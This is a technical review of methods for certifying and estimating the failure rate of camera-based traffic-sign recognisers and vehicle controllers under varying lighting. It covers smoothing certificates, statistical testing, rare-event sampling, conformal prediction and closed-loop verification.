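All these results assume that successive changes combine exactly, but in a real camera they don't. Suppose a letter pixel has the value 0.9. A shift of 0.2 clips it at 1, and a later shift of −0.2 brings it to 0.8, not back to 0.9. The copies that the voting classifier makes of an overexposed photograph therefore differ from those in the calculation.

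Li and colleagues leave out clipping, so their certificates, like the Airbus proofs, cover pixel values that no camera records. With clipping, a shift of 1.14, the radius in the earlier example, would turn every photograph completely white, and no classifier could still read the sign.

The paper suggests treating the two clipping levels as extra parameters but doesn't test this. It may be harder than the paper implies. The paper's definition requires that, when one change follows another, different second changes always lead to different overall results, but once an image has been clipped at 0.8, clipping it again at 0.9 or at 0.95 makes no difference.

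Rounding causes a similar problem. Muravev and Petiushko found that the error from storing a gamma-changed image with 8 bits per colour is usually too large to ignore. They therefore add an inner vote, in which the classifier votes over noisy versions of each gamma-changed copy. The random pixel noise makes it robust to small errors of any pattern. An outer vote then combines the results across the gamma changes. The numbers of copies multiply, so 100 noisy versions of each of 1,000 gamma-changed copies would take 100,000 runs of the classifier.

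The remedy also weakens the certificate. Muravev and Petiushko chose an error limit that holds for 90% of images and subtracted the remaining risk, about 0.11 in total, from p_A. Ignoring rounding, a vote share of 0.99 would certify gamma exponents from 0.12 to 2.58. After the subtraction, the range is at most 0.43 to 1.75, and they cut it further to the interval for which they had measured the error. Certified accuracy dropped significantly, partly because they had to use fewer gamma-changed copies than before.

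These studies include no equally practical remedy for clipping. Engineers can limit the certified range to shifts that clip few pixels, or use raw data from a sensor whose dynamic range extends above the brightness of the sign.

### Voting compared with outright proof

| | Outright proof | Voting certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | the classifier itself | the majority vote over altered copies |
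| Strength | certain, if the verifier is correct | stated confidence for each image |
| What engineers need | the network's weights | the network's answers |
| Network size | often a few million weights | about 25 million in the ImageNet tests, with no fixed limit |
| Cost in operation | one run per image | many runs per image |

The first row matters most for a car. If the original classifier answers "stop" on 95% of the altered copies, it gets the other 5% wrong, and the certificate doesn't rule out those errors. If a team certifies the voting version but installs the original to save computing time, the guarantee doesn't apply to the classifier in the car.

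Voting is rarely worthwhile for brightness alone. Running the original classifier on all 511 whole-number shifts takes fewer runs than the 688 votes in the example, accounts for clipping and gives a definite answer for the recorded photograph. Voting becomes useful when several parameters vary together. Changing brightness and then contrast can produce up to 33.5 million images per photograph, but the number of votes needed for a given confidence doesn't depend on how many images are possible.

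Some large networks offer a guarantee that holds with certainty because their design limits how fast their scores can change with the image. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales this design to between one and two billion weights. In a comparison in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), the largest version of LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet for pixel noise of Euclidean length 0.14, while voting with a much smaller network reaches 56.1%.

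Neither figure is useful for lighting, because a brightness shift of that length changes each value in a 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph by less than a tenth of one 8-bit level.

### Certificates and security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a system secure. Their main point is that the certified answer may already be wrong, which also applies to outright proofs. For example, a classifier that returned the same class with a vote share of 0.75 for every input would be certified on every image but useless. If an attacker has already made a stop sign look like a "yield" sign to the classifier, "yield" may be certified too.

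They add that certificates can help an attacker, because a certified range shows where not to search for failures. A certificate against one kind of change may also not protect against another. They worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other safeguards.

Cullen and colleagues also respond to two objections to their position. The first is that partial protection is better than none, and they reply that it can make people complacent. The second is that certificates are currently tools for specialists, who can learn their limits, and they reply that people without technical training will eventually rely on these claims.

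How much this criticism matters for lighting depends on how engineers use the certificates. Certified accuracy on a labelled test set counts only correct answers, so certified mistakes don't inflate it. But there is no correct label to check against on the road, so a car can't treat a certificate as evidence that it has read a sign correctly. The argument about helping attackers matters little when the lighting changes because of low sun or a tunnel exit, but it does apply when someone projects light onto a sign.

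The criticism that comparisons are lacking still applies. The yearly verification competition leaves out smoothing, so engineers have little basis for comparing the computation needed for voting with that needed for proofs.

### Cheaper and wider certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation by replacing most certificates with a confidence threshold. They compute full certificates for 200 to 500 unlabelled images, then set the threshold so that the classifier's confidence on a noisy copy rarely exceeds it for images that could not be certified. For each new image, they run the classifier on a single noisy copy and approve the answer if its confidence exceeds the threshold.

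On ImageNet, with pixel noise of length 0.14, the method cut the total from 2,000 runs per image to 51, of which 50 are used to choose the answer. It approved 56% of the images, compared with 70% for full certificates. A second version, which runs the full certificate whenever the quick check does not approve an image, approved 72% but needed an average of 829 runs.

The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. In these tests, it ensures that the quick check approves an answer changed by a disturbance for an average of at most 5% of future images. The errors may be concentrated in one class, so the error rate for rare signs could be much higher than average. The guarantee also assumes that the undisturbed images resemble those used to set the threshold, so it would not cover night driving if the threshold were set on daytime photographs. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses such as checking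 large datasets, where occasional wrong approvals are tolerable.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) widens the certified range by choosing the spread σ separately for each image. A small spread preserves accuracy near the original image, but certifying larger changes requires a larger spread. The radius is derived for a spread that stays the same when the image changes, so the method uses a second voting network to choose the spread and certifies that this choice stays constant. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the error probabilities of the two certificates add up.

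On CIFAR-10, at radii from 0.5 to 1, certified accuracy was 15.6% to 20% higher in relative terms than with earlier methods that adapt the noise to each image. On ImageNet, the gains were 8.6% to 17.1% at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. The second network increases the running time by about 60%.

Both studies use pixel noise in their image tests. The quick check is designed to work with other kinds of random change. Choosing the spread for each image could also suit lighting, since a dark photograph can withstand more brightening than a bright one. Neither method solves the clipping problem.

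## Estimating how often lighting causes a misreading

A proof or a voting certificate covers one photograph, but a manufacturer needs to know how many signs a car will misread in a year of driving. That depends on the failure rate, the probability that the recogniser misreads or misses a sign when signs and light vary as they do in use. The requirement is then that the failure rate stays below some value p under stated conditions, rather than that the recogniser never fails within a given range.

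In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argue for estimating how often a network fails instead of verifying that it never does, because engineers will almost never train a perfectly robust large network and most uses tolerate a small risk. A verifier also returns the same answer, "not robust", for a network that fails at one lighting setting in ten and for one that fails at one in a billion.

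### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a recogniser fails on a share p of signs, and each test is an independent random draw from the conditions of use. The recogniser passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers who want this probability to be at most α need

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

If 2,995 independent trials all succeed, they support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence (p = 0.001, α = 0.05, n = 2,995). Supporting a rate below 1 in a million requires about 3 million successes with no failures. At this confidence level, n is close to 3/p when p is small.

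The 95% confidence level means that a recogniser that misreads 1 sign in 1,000 or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular recogniser meets the limit. Even a recogniser that misreads 1 sign in 3,000, a third of the limit, would pass only 37% of the time.

Testers who allow one failure need about 4,740 tests, and they have to decide to allow it before they start. Suppose they plan 2,995 tests, see one failure and carry on to 4,740. A recogniser with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 then has two chances to pass, and passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to shorten road tests, warns against extending a test like this and reports that the example in ISO 21448 uses 67% confidence. For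 a limit of 1 in 1,000, 67% confidence takes 1,109 successes, compared with 4,603 for 99%.

### Why video frames and old software count for less

At 30 frames a second, 2,995 frames are about 100 seconds of video. If each sign stays in view for 2.5 seconds, the video shows only 40 signs, and frames of the same sign are not independent tests. The German benchmark's test set has the same problem. If a classifier read all 12,630 images correctly and the images were independent, the result would support a failure rate of at most about 1 in 4,200. If the classifier always read the 30 images of a sign either all correctly or all incorrectly, the set would amount to only 421 tests, which would support a rate of at most about 1 in 140. The limit the test set actually supports is somewhere between these two.

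Counting signs instead of frames removes only part of the dependence between observations, because all the signs on one drive towards a low sun are filmed under the same sun, through the same dirt on the windscreen and with the same camera.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that the inputs to a system follow a path, and once the path enters a region where the software fails, it tends to stay there for a while. Their model has two parameters: the overall probability of failure and the probability of failing again immediately after a failure. If these are 1 in 1,000 and 90%, failures come in runs of ten on average. A recogniser with these values would process 2,995 frames without a failure 74% of the time, although the chance should be at most 5% under the zero-failure rule.

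Salako and Zhao found that assuming test results are independent does not always make a claim too optimistic. They also found cases in which a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. One explanation is that scattered failures are evidence that failures don't cluster, whereas a perfect record may just mean that the test never reached a cluster.

A software update weakens earlier test evidence because a retrained network can fail on images that the previous version read correctly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test evidence only for the version that produced it, and calls for some road testing of every new version. Engineers can avoid much of the driving by replaying recorded video through the new software, which Betschinske and colleagues describe as common practice. Replay is not valid if the camera or its mounting changes,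 or if the recogniser helps to set the exposure, as in Lens, because the updated system would have recorded different images. Once developers have used the failures in a recording to correct the network, good results on that recording no longer show how the network handles new roads.

### Demonstrating safety by driving

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show how their rates of death and injury compare with those of human drivers in the United States. The table gives these distances.

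| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no worse than this rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of showing it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

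A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and also need other methods, such as simulation.

Misread signs are much more common than deaths, so a sign recogniser is easier to test. Even a few thousand independent signs can be informative, and most of the work is finding and labelling them.

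*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations like these use a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact zero-failure rule. It also matters little for the 8.8 billion figure, because that distance assumes 96 deaths, enough for the approximation to be fairly accurate.

A more important reply concerns what engineers know before the first test drive. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from a prior confidence θ that the system already meets a strict goal ε. They then assume the worst about everything else, which puts the remaining doubt at failure rates just above the limit p, where testing has the most trouble detecting it. For 95% confidence after a test without failures, their result is approximately

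n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Someone who is 90% confident before testing that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to claim that it is at least as safe as they are. With 10% prior confidence, they need 476 million miles, which is more than Kalra and Paddock require. For a sign recogniser with a misreading limit of 1 in 1,000 and a goal of 1 in 100,000, the same formula gives about 750 correct readings in a row at 90% prior confidence and 5,200 at 10%. These numbers aren't strictly comparable with 2,995, because "confidence" here is a probability about the recogniser itself.

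The method loses its advantage once failures occur. Showing a death rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths takes 79 billion miles with this method, even with strong prior confidence, compared with 5 billion in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The method can also estimate how much more driving an updated version needs. After 69 million miles with the old version, engineers who are 99% sure that the new one is no worse need another 19 million miles, or 170 million if they are only 80% sure.

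The approach then depends on justifying θ, and there is no accepted way to derive a figure such as 90% confidence from a set of lighting proofs. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a member of the team defends the approach as more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's, arguing that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence in advance, but concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

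### Testing more often where failures are likely

Another way to save tests is to collect more images from difficult conditions. Suppose low sun fills 0.1% of driving time, signs appear at the same rate in all conditions, and the recogniser misreads 2% of signs in low sun. Low sun then contributes

0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002

or 2 misreadings per 100,000 signs. In a random sample, testers would meet one such failure in about 50,000 images. If they collect 1,000 low-sun images instead, they can expect about 20, which would otherwise take a million images.

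With 20 failures in 1,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for the misreading rate in low sun is about 1.2% to 3.1%. The overall figure also depends on the assumption that 0.1% of images are taken in low sun, which the 1,000 images cannot check. If the true share is 0.3%, low sun contributes 6 misreadings per 100,000 images, and collecting more low-sun images would not reveal the error. The 1,000 images must also be typical of low sun. If the testers looked for the most dazzling scenes, 2% is too high for other low-sun scenes.

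Betschinske and colleagues describe a method, also in ISO 21448, that accounts for both uncertainties. Testers estimate an upper limit for each factor, multiply the limits, and add the two error probabilities. If they are 97.5% confident from driving logs that low sun fills at most 0.15% of the time, and 97.5% confident from the images that the misreading rate in low sun is at most 3.1%, they can be at least 95% confident that low sun's contribution to the overall misreading rate is at most 4.7 per 100,000.

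*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) shows why the limits matter. It tests a YOLO detector on 181,000 driving-simulator images from 500 approaches to an obstacle, and estimates the probability of detection for each 5-metre step in distance. A model of the braking system then uses these probabilities to estimate how often the car stays safe. The model's range of answers never contained the true value when it used single best estimates of the probabilities, but did for every choice of distance step when it used the paper's widened intervals.

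### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends the low-sun calculation to conditions that vary continuously. Let π(x) be the probability density of condition x in real use, and q(x) the density with which the testers choose it. They draw n conditions from q, run the recogniser on each, and give every failure the weight π(x)/q(x):

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of π(x)/q(x) over all failures

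For example, if half of 2,000 test images are taken in low sun, each low-sun failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. Twenty such failures add 20 × 0.002/2,000, or 2 per 100,000 again. The other images have a weight of almost 2, so one failure among them would add 100 per 100,000, fifty times as much as all the low-sun failures. Oversampling low sun therefore measures its contribution well, but measuring the contribution of ordinary light still requires a large separate test.

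Choosing q is the difficult part. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) gives the basic condition that q must be able to produce every kind of failure that can occur in use. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three separate failure regions, where an earlier method missed one and gave a biased estimate of the failure probability.

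O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied the method to a simulated car that a neural network steered, using rendered camera images and laser-scanner data. The car drove along 2 km of motorway among five others, whose positions, speeds and driving styles varied at random. An event counted as dangerous if the time to a collision fell below a threshold. The researchers found q with the cross-entropy method:

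1. Draw 1,000 situations from the current q, which at first equals π, and simulate each one.
2. Pick out the most dangerous 1%.
3. Shift q towards these situations, using the weights to correct for the way q chose them.
4. Repeat, 20 times in all, then draw a fresh sample from the best q for the final estimate.

Sampling from the final q produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events as plain random sampling. At the strictest threshold, 50,000 simulations from q gave an estimate of 5.9 ± 1.8 per 100,000, compared with 11.3 ± 4.6 from 50,000 simulations using plain random sampling. Precision improved, but by less than one might expect from an 18-fold increase in dangerous events, and this comparison doesn't count the 20,000 simulations used to find q. At the loosest of the four thresholds, plain sampling was more precise.

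The importance-sampling estimate was also lower at all four thresholds, and less than half as large at one of them (19 compared with 43 per 100,000). This could be due to chance or to a q that rarely generates some kinds of dangerous cases. Lighting was not one of the random factors, so for sign recognition the study is evidence only about the method. Betschinske and colleagues found no published road test that uses importance sampling to choose its routes. One reason is that a route has so many properties that its π(x) is hard to write down.

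### Multilevel splitting

Plain sampling needs about 100/p runs to estimate a failure probability p to within 10%, according to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). Multilevel splitting reduces the number of runs by breaking one rare event into a chain of more common ones. Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. For a stop sign, the method would track the classifier's margin for "stop", which reaches zero when the classifier fails.

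The tester draws 10,000 lighting settings from π and keeps the 10% with the smallest margins. Copies of these survivors bring the number back to 10,000. Each copy then takes many small random steps, and the software rejects any step that raises the margin above the current level. The steps are chosen so that the copies spread out as π would spread them within the permitted region. The tester again keeps the worst 10%, and continues until the level reaches zero. A run might look like this:

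| Round | Margin at or below | Share of the current settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 5 | 0 (failure) | 40% |

The failure probability is the product of the shares, 0.1⁴ × 0.4, or 4 per 100,000.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network violates 172 of 500 properties. Splitting found violations of all 172, usually in about 3 seconds each. Plain sampling took about 3 minutes each and missed 8, even with 10 billion samples. On image classifiers with random pixel noise, including one with about 2 million weights, the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to find them.

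Splitting needs fewer runs than plain sampling only when failures are very rare. With Webb and colleagues' settings for the small network, each round of steps takes 10 million runs, while plain sampling could estimate the example's failure rate of 4 per 100,000 with 2.5 million runs in total. At a rate of 1 in 10 billion, plain sampling would need a trillion runs and splitting about 100 million.

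Like a guided search, splitting can overlook failures, for example if most surviving samples cluster at dark settings and none reach a narrow range of glare. The method stops and returns zero when its running estimate falls below a preset minimum, which does not prove that there are no failures. Webb and colleagues also advise against relying on the method where an attacker chooses the input. Each result applies to only one image, so testers have to average over many randomly drawn images to estimate a failure rate for the road.

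*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling for engineering problems with several failure regions. Lighting could well be such a problem, since both too much and too little light cause errors.

### Conformal prediction and its coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction lets the recogniser give several answers when it is unsure, and limits how often the right answer is missing to a chosen rate α. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Engineers run the trained classifier on n labelled calibration images that it has not seen. Each image gets a score for how badly the classifier did, for example 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position k = (n + 1)(1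 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new image, the system returns every label whose score would not exceed the threshold.

With 999 calibration images and α = 0.05, k is 950. If the 950th score is 0.7, the system returns every label with a probability of at least 0.3. For a clear photograph with probabilities of 0.84 for "stop" and 0.11 for "yield", it returns only "stop". For a dim photograph with 0.5 for "stop" and 0.4 for "yield", it returns both, and the car could slow down until it has a better view.

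The returned set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 95%, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. This is because, if the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined list, so it is among the lowest 950 at least 95% of the time.

This guarantee is an average over all images. If 0.1% of them show low sun, the prediction set could omit the correct label in every low-sun image, and the average would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. A 5% miss rate is also 50 times a target of 1 in 1,000. For that target, engineers need at least 999 calibration images to get any useful threshold, and the prediction sets get larger as the target gets stricter.

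The argument fails when the lighting changes, because the new image no longer comes from the same source. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) measures the effect on digitally altered photographs. Averaged over the types of alteration, 79% of the sets contained the correct label at the mildest of three strengths, 59% at the next and 30% at the greatest. The average set grew only from 2.7 labels to 3.3, so a user could hardly have detected the drop from the size of the sets. In the same comparison, a version that kept the share near 90% at the greatest strength returned 339 labels per image, too many for a driver-assistance system to use.

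Reweighting can restore the guarantee if engineers know how the conditions have changed. According to *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026), each calibration image gets a weight equal to its likelihood under the new conditions divided by its likelihood under the old ones. If low sun rises from 0.1% of images to 1%, each low-sun image gets a weight of 10. This works only if the weights are right and the same image still has the same label. It can't help with night driving if the calibration set contains no night images to reweight.

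The mix of signs matters as well as the light. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee also fails when some classes become more common and others rarer, as stop signs would when a car leaves the city for the motorway. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tests mixtures of 26 image domains. The standard method fell short of its target in some mixtures, while three adaptive methods met it in all of them. Another method, which calibrates for the worst case, also did, but it included the correct label far more often than necessary.

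*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. Training included random changes in brightness and contrast of up to 20%. This may make the network more robust, but the conformal guarantee still covers only lighting like that in the calibration images.

### Who chooses the distribution of conditions

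For a car, the manufacturer usually decides how often each condition occurs, and can base this on weather records and logs from test drives and customers' cars. The manufacturer benefits from a low estimate for difficult conditions, so an assessor should check these estimates as carefully as the test results.

Small errors in the assumed distribution can greatly change the estimated failure rate, because failures often lie in the distribution's tails. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) estimates how often a neural network fails to detect a runway in simulated landings. It assumes that the angle of approach follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3° and a standard deviation of 0.5°, and suggests learning such distributions from past flights. If the network failed only above 4.5°, it would fail in 0.13% of landings under this distribution.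 With a standard deviation of 0.75°, it would fail in 2.3%, about 17 times as often, even though the network and test results are the same. The study varies only the angle and the distance, so its estimate doesn't cover changes in light.

Errors in these estimates also carry over into later calculations. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), the modelled probability of an accident was visibly higher when the car had a 1 in 1,000 chance of overlooking a hazard than when the chance was 1 in 10,000. An engineer who misjudges how often the sun is low could make a tenfold error in the probability used in the accident model.

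O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their estimated accident probability is meaningful only if the assumed traffic is realistic, but they add that the search still finds dangerous situations when the traffic is unrealistic. The failures from such a test are therefore worth keeping even if nobody trusts the estimate.

Publishing the misreading rate for each condition, along with the assumed share of driving time spent in it, would let others correct the total. For example, if the misreading rate in low sun is 2%, a commuter who spends 1% of driving time facing the sun would have 20 misreadings per 100,000 signs from this cause, ten times the average driver's figure. Others could not make this correction for a condition left out of the estimate, such as a blue stop sign at dusk, because it would have no published rate.

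## Checking the whole driving system, before and during use

A failure rate counts misread and missed signs, but these errors cause harm only if the car then does the wrong thing. The recogniser passes its readings to software that follows each sign over successive frames, compares it with map data and other sensors, and decides whether to brake. Each of these steps can cancel an error, but some fail in the same lighting conditions as the recogniser.

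### From a misread frame to a wrong action

One bad frame is usually harmless, because the car sees the same sign again a fraction of a second later. The car may also do the right thing for another reason, such as already stopping behind a queue. A bad frame matters if the software acts on a single reading, if the error persists, or if the correct reading comes too late. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s² needs 32 m to stop. If it first reads the stop sign 20 m before the line, it has to brake at 4.8 m/s².

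Suppose the recogniser has ten frames to find a stop sign and a 0.1 probability of missing it in each. If the errors are independent, the probability of missing the sign in all ten frames is 0.1¹⁰, or once in 10 billion approaches. If the misses come from glare that hides the sign in every frame of one approach in ten, that probability is 0.1. The table adds a case between these two, in which glare hides the sign in every frame of 1% of approaches and the other misses are independent.

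| Cause of the misses | Frames missed | Approaches with all ten frames missed |
|---|---|---|
| independent errors | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| glare on 1% of approaches, otherwise independent errors | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| glare on 10% of approaches | 10% | 1 in 10 |

A test that counts frames gives the same score in all three cases. More frames wouldn't help much, because with 20 frames the second row would still be 1 in 100.

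Checking pairs of frames can also make the system seem safer than it is. In the second row, a frame that follows a miss is itself a miss 18% of the time, compared with 10% if the errors were independent. Despite this small difference, the system is 100 million times as likely to miss a sign completely as it would be with independent errors. Engineers therefore need to count whole approaches and record how many had a sign that the system missed in every frame.

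Software that combines frames must also guard against false readings. If the recogniser wrongly reports a stop sign in 1% of frames and the car brakes at the first report, it would brake for a non-existent sign in nearly 10% of ten-frame stretches. If errors are independent, requiring three reports out of ten reduces false braking to about 1 in 8,800 stretches and still confirms all but 1 in 2.7 million real signs. But a reflection that looks like a stop sign for half a second produces many false reports in a row, which can trigger braking, and a run of misses in glare can leave a real sign unconfirmed.

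Combining frames can also prolong an error. The night-time recogniser Edge-TSR changes a sign's settled name only on strong evidence, so if low sun distorts the first few readings, the wrong name may remain after the glare has gone.

### Maps and other sensors

The same reasoning applies to a second source of information, such as a map. If the camera system misses 1% of stop signs and the map lacks 2% of them, both would fail on 0.02% of signs, or 1 in 5,000, if their errors were independent. However, the errors can share causes. Road crews put up temporary signs that no map contains yet, often in dusty places and at unusual angles, where the camera also does worse. If the map lacks half of the signs that the camera misses, both fail on 1 sign in 200, which is 25 times as often.

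The value of a second sensor depends on what blinds the first. Another camera facing the same way is exposed to the same glare from the sun. A laser scanner works in the dark and can detect the shape of a sign, but the camera usually has to read the symbol. Radar works in glare and fog and can detect a vehicle ahead, but it can't read signs. The map is therefore the most useful backup for the meaning of a sign, while radar and laser scanners are better backups for detecting obstacles.

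Engineers also have to decide what the car does when two sources disagree. If it stops whenever either the camera or the map reports a stop sign, it misses fewer signs but also stops for false reports from either one. For a speed limit, it can use the lower value until it has better evidence, which is safe on an empty road but less so on a motorway where the traffic behind doesn't expect it to slow down.

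### Proving a vehicle safe under a bound on its errors

In a moving vehicle, each image influences the steering or braking, which changes where the camera takes the next image. Closed-loop verification analyses this whole cycle. Engineers usually can't describe the camera and the network with a formula, so they replace both with a bound on their errors. They then prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as the errors are within that bound, and test separately whether the errors stay within it in different light.

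For example, a car approaches a stop line at 15 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 22.5 m to stop. Its software estimates the distance to the line 20 times a second and starts braking when the estimate falls to 30 m. Let e be the largest relative error. In the worst case, every estimate is too long by this factor, so the estimate reaches 30 m only when the true distance is 30/(1 + e). The car may travel another 0.75 m before the next frame. It stops in time if

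30/(1 + e) − 0.75 ≥ 22.5

which holds for any error up to 29%. If the errors stay below 15% in shade but reach 45% in low sun, the proof covers shade and not low sun.

The proof covers the case in which every frame is wrong by 29% in the same direction, so it does not assume that errors are independent. It also provides a requirement for the perception software based on the vehicle's task. For a stop sign, the corresponding requirement might be one confirmed reading at least 40 m before the line, whatever happens in the other frames.

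The same errors can be harmless with one controller and dangerous with another. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares steering rules for an aircraft that follows a taxiway by camera, using an error bound wide enough to cover 99.7% of the errors observed. One rule kept the aircraft safe even under the worst errors within that bound. Another reacted too strongly to the estimated heading, and the aircraft drifted off course while its estimates showed it aligned with the centreline. Improving the controller may therefore sometimes be easier than improving the network.

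### Automatic landing in changing light

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Refining Perception Contracts* to find the lighting conditions in which a simulated aircraft can land by camera. The aircraft starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point and, to be safe, must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and direction. The researchers varied the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1.0 is normal, and the angle of a simulated sun from about −6° to 34° relative to the runway.

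They call the bound a perception contract. For every true position, it gives a range in which the estimate should lie. Their algorithm finds the contract and the acceptable lighting together:

1. Simulate 40,000 images from many positions and in many lighting conditions, and fit a range that contains at least 91% of the estimates.
2. Calculate every position the aircraft could reach if its estimates stay within that range.
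3. If some of these positions lie outside the boxes, split the starting area into smaller parts, remove the lighting conditions with the largest errors and fit a new range.
4. Stop when all reachable positions lie inside the boxes, or when the algorithm has found starting positions and lighting for which the aircraft must leave them.

For one starting area, the algorithm took 12 rounds to remove the difficult lighting conditions. These included much of the range below 0.6 and above 1.15 in ambient light, and a patch of almost normal ambient light (0.95 to 1.1) with the sun at about 14° to 23°, where glare made the runway too bright for the network. With the sun at the same angle and ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, the system worked well because the sun made up for the dim surroundings. A test that varied the sun only in normal light, or dimmed the light only with the sun straight ahead,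 would have missed one of these effects.

The aircraft landed safely in all 30 random simulations within the accepted lighting, and failed in 8 of 10 outside it. From a second starting area, the algorithm reported a failure, and the aircraft left the boxes in all 30 simulations of that failure.

The theorem behind the method requires every estimate to lie within the contract, but only 92.4% did. In the 30 safe landings, the share was 98.6%, so about 14 of the roughly 1,000 estimates in each landing fell outside the contract. One of these landings left the region calculated as reachable, although it stayed inside the boxes. The evidence that real landings with this system are safe would therefore come partly from the proof and partly from the 30 simulations, which alone support a failure rate below about 1 in 10 at 95% confidence.

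The contract held even less often in the study's second case, a drone that flies through a series of gates in fog and dim light. Only 72.4% of the estimates fell within it, yet the drone completed all 20 simulations in the accepted conditions and failed in 19 of 20 outside them. Isolated violations seem to do little harm in both systems, perhaps because the next good estimate corrects the course. A run of violations in glare would be more serious, but the percentage of estimates inside the contract doesn't show whether violations were isolated or consecutive.

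Engineers can also calculate a probability of failure instead of proving safety under a bound. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) calculates how likely a taxiing aircraft is to eventually leave the taxiway or turn too far. If such a calculation treats correlated errors as independent from one image to the next, ten misses in a row look almost impossible, as in the first row of the stop sign table. Engineers can avoid this by modeling glare as a condition that starts, lasts for some time and ends, with a separate error rate while it lasts.

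### Emergency braking with a generated camera image

Engineers can replace the camera with a neural network that generates images, rather than with a bound, and then verify this network together with the rest of the system. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett did this in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) for a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. Their generator takes the car's state and a few numbers for physical conditions such as lighting, and returns a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels. A second network uses this image to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and a third chooses how hard to brake, 20 times a second.

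The researchers divided the possible starting distances and speeds into a grid of 100 × 100 cells. For each cell, the software first simulates many starts in different conditions and looks for a collision. If it finds none, it calculates which states the car could reach from the cell. It can also work backwards from a collision to the states that could lead to it, and show that the car never reaches them. In an older, greyscale version of the problem, the software proved 6,536 cells safe, 3,774 of them using this backward step.

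| Image generator | Method | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided | Processor time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| older, greyscale | earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| older, greyscale | new procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| new, colour | new procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The colour problem is unfinished mainly because the software had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

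The greyscale result is complete, but nobody can tell which weather or light its proof covers, because the older generator varies its images through random numbers with no physical meaning. The new generator's inputs are physical quantities with stated ranges. The proof allows these quantities to change freely from one frame to the next, so it still holds when frames are correlated, as an error bound does, even if the light stays at its worst for the whole approach.

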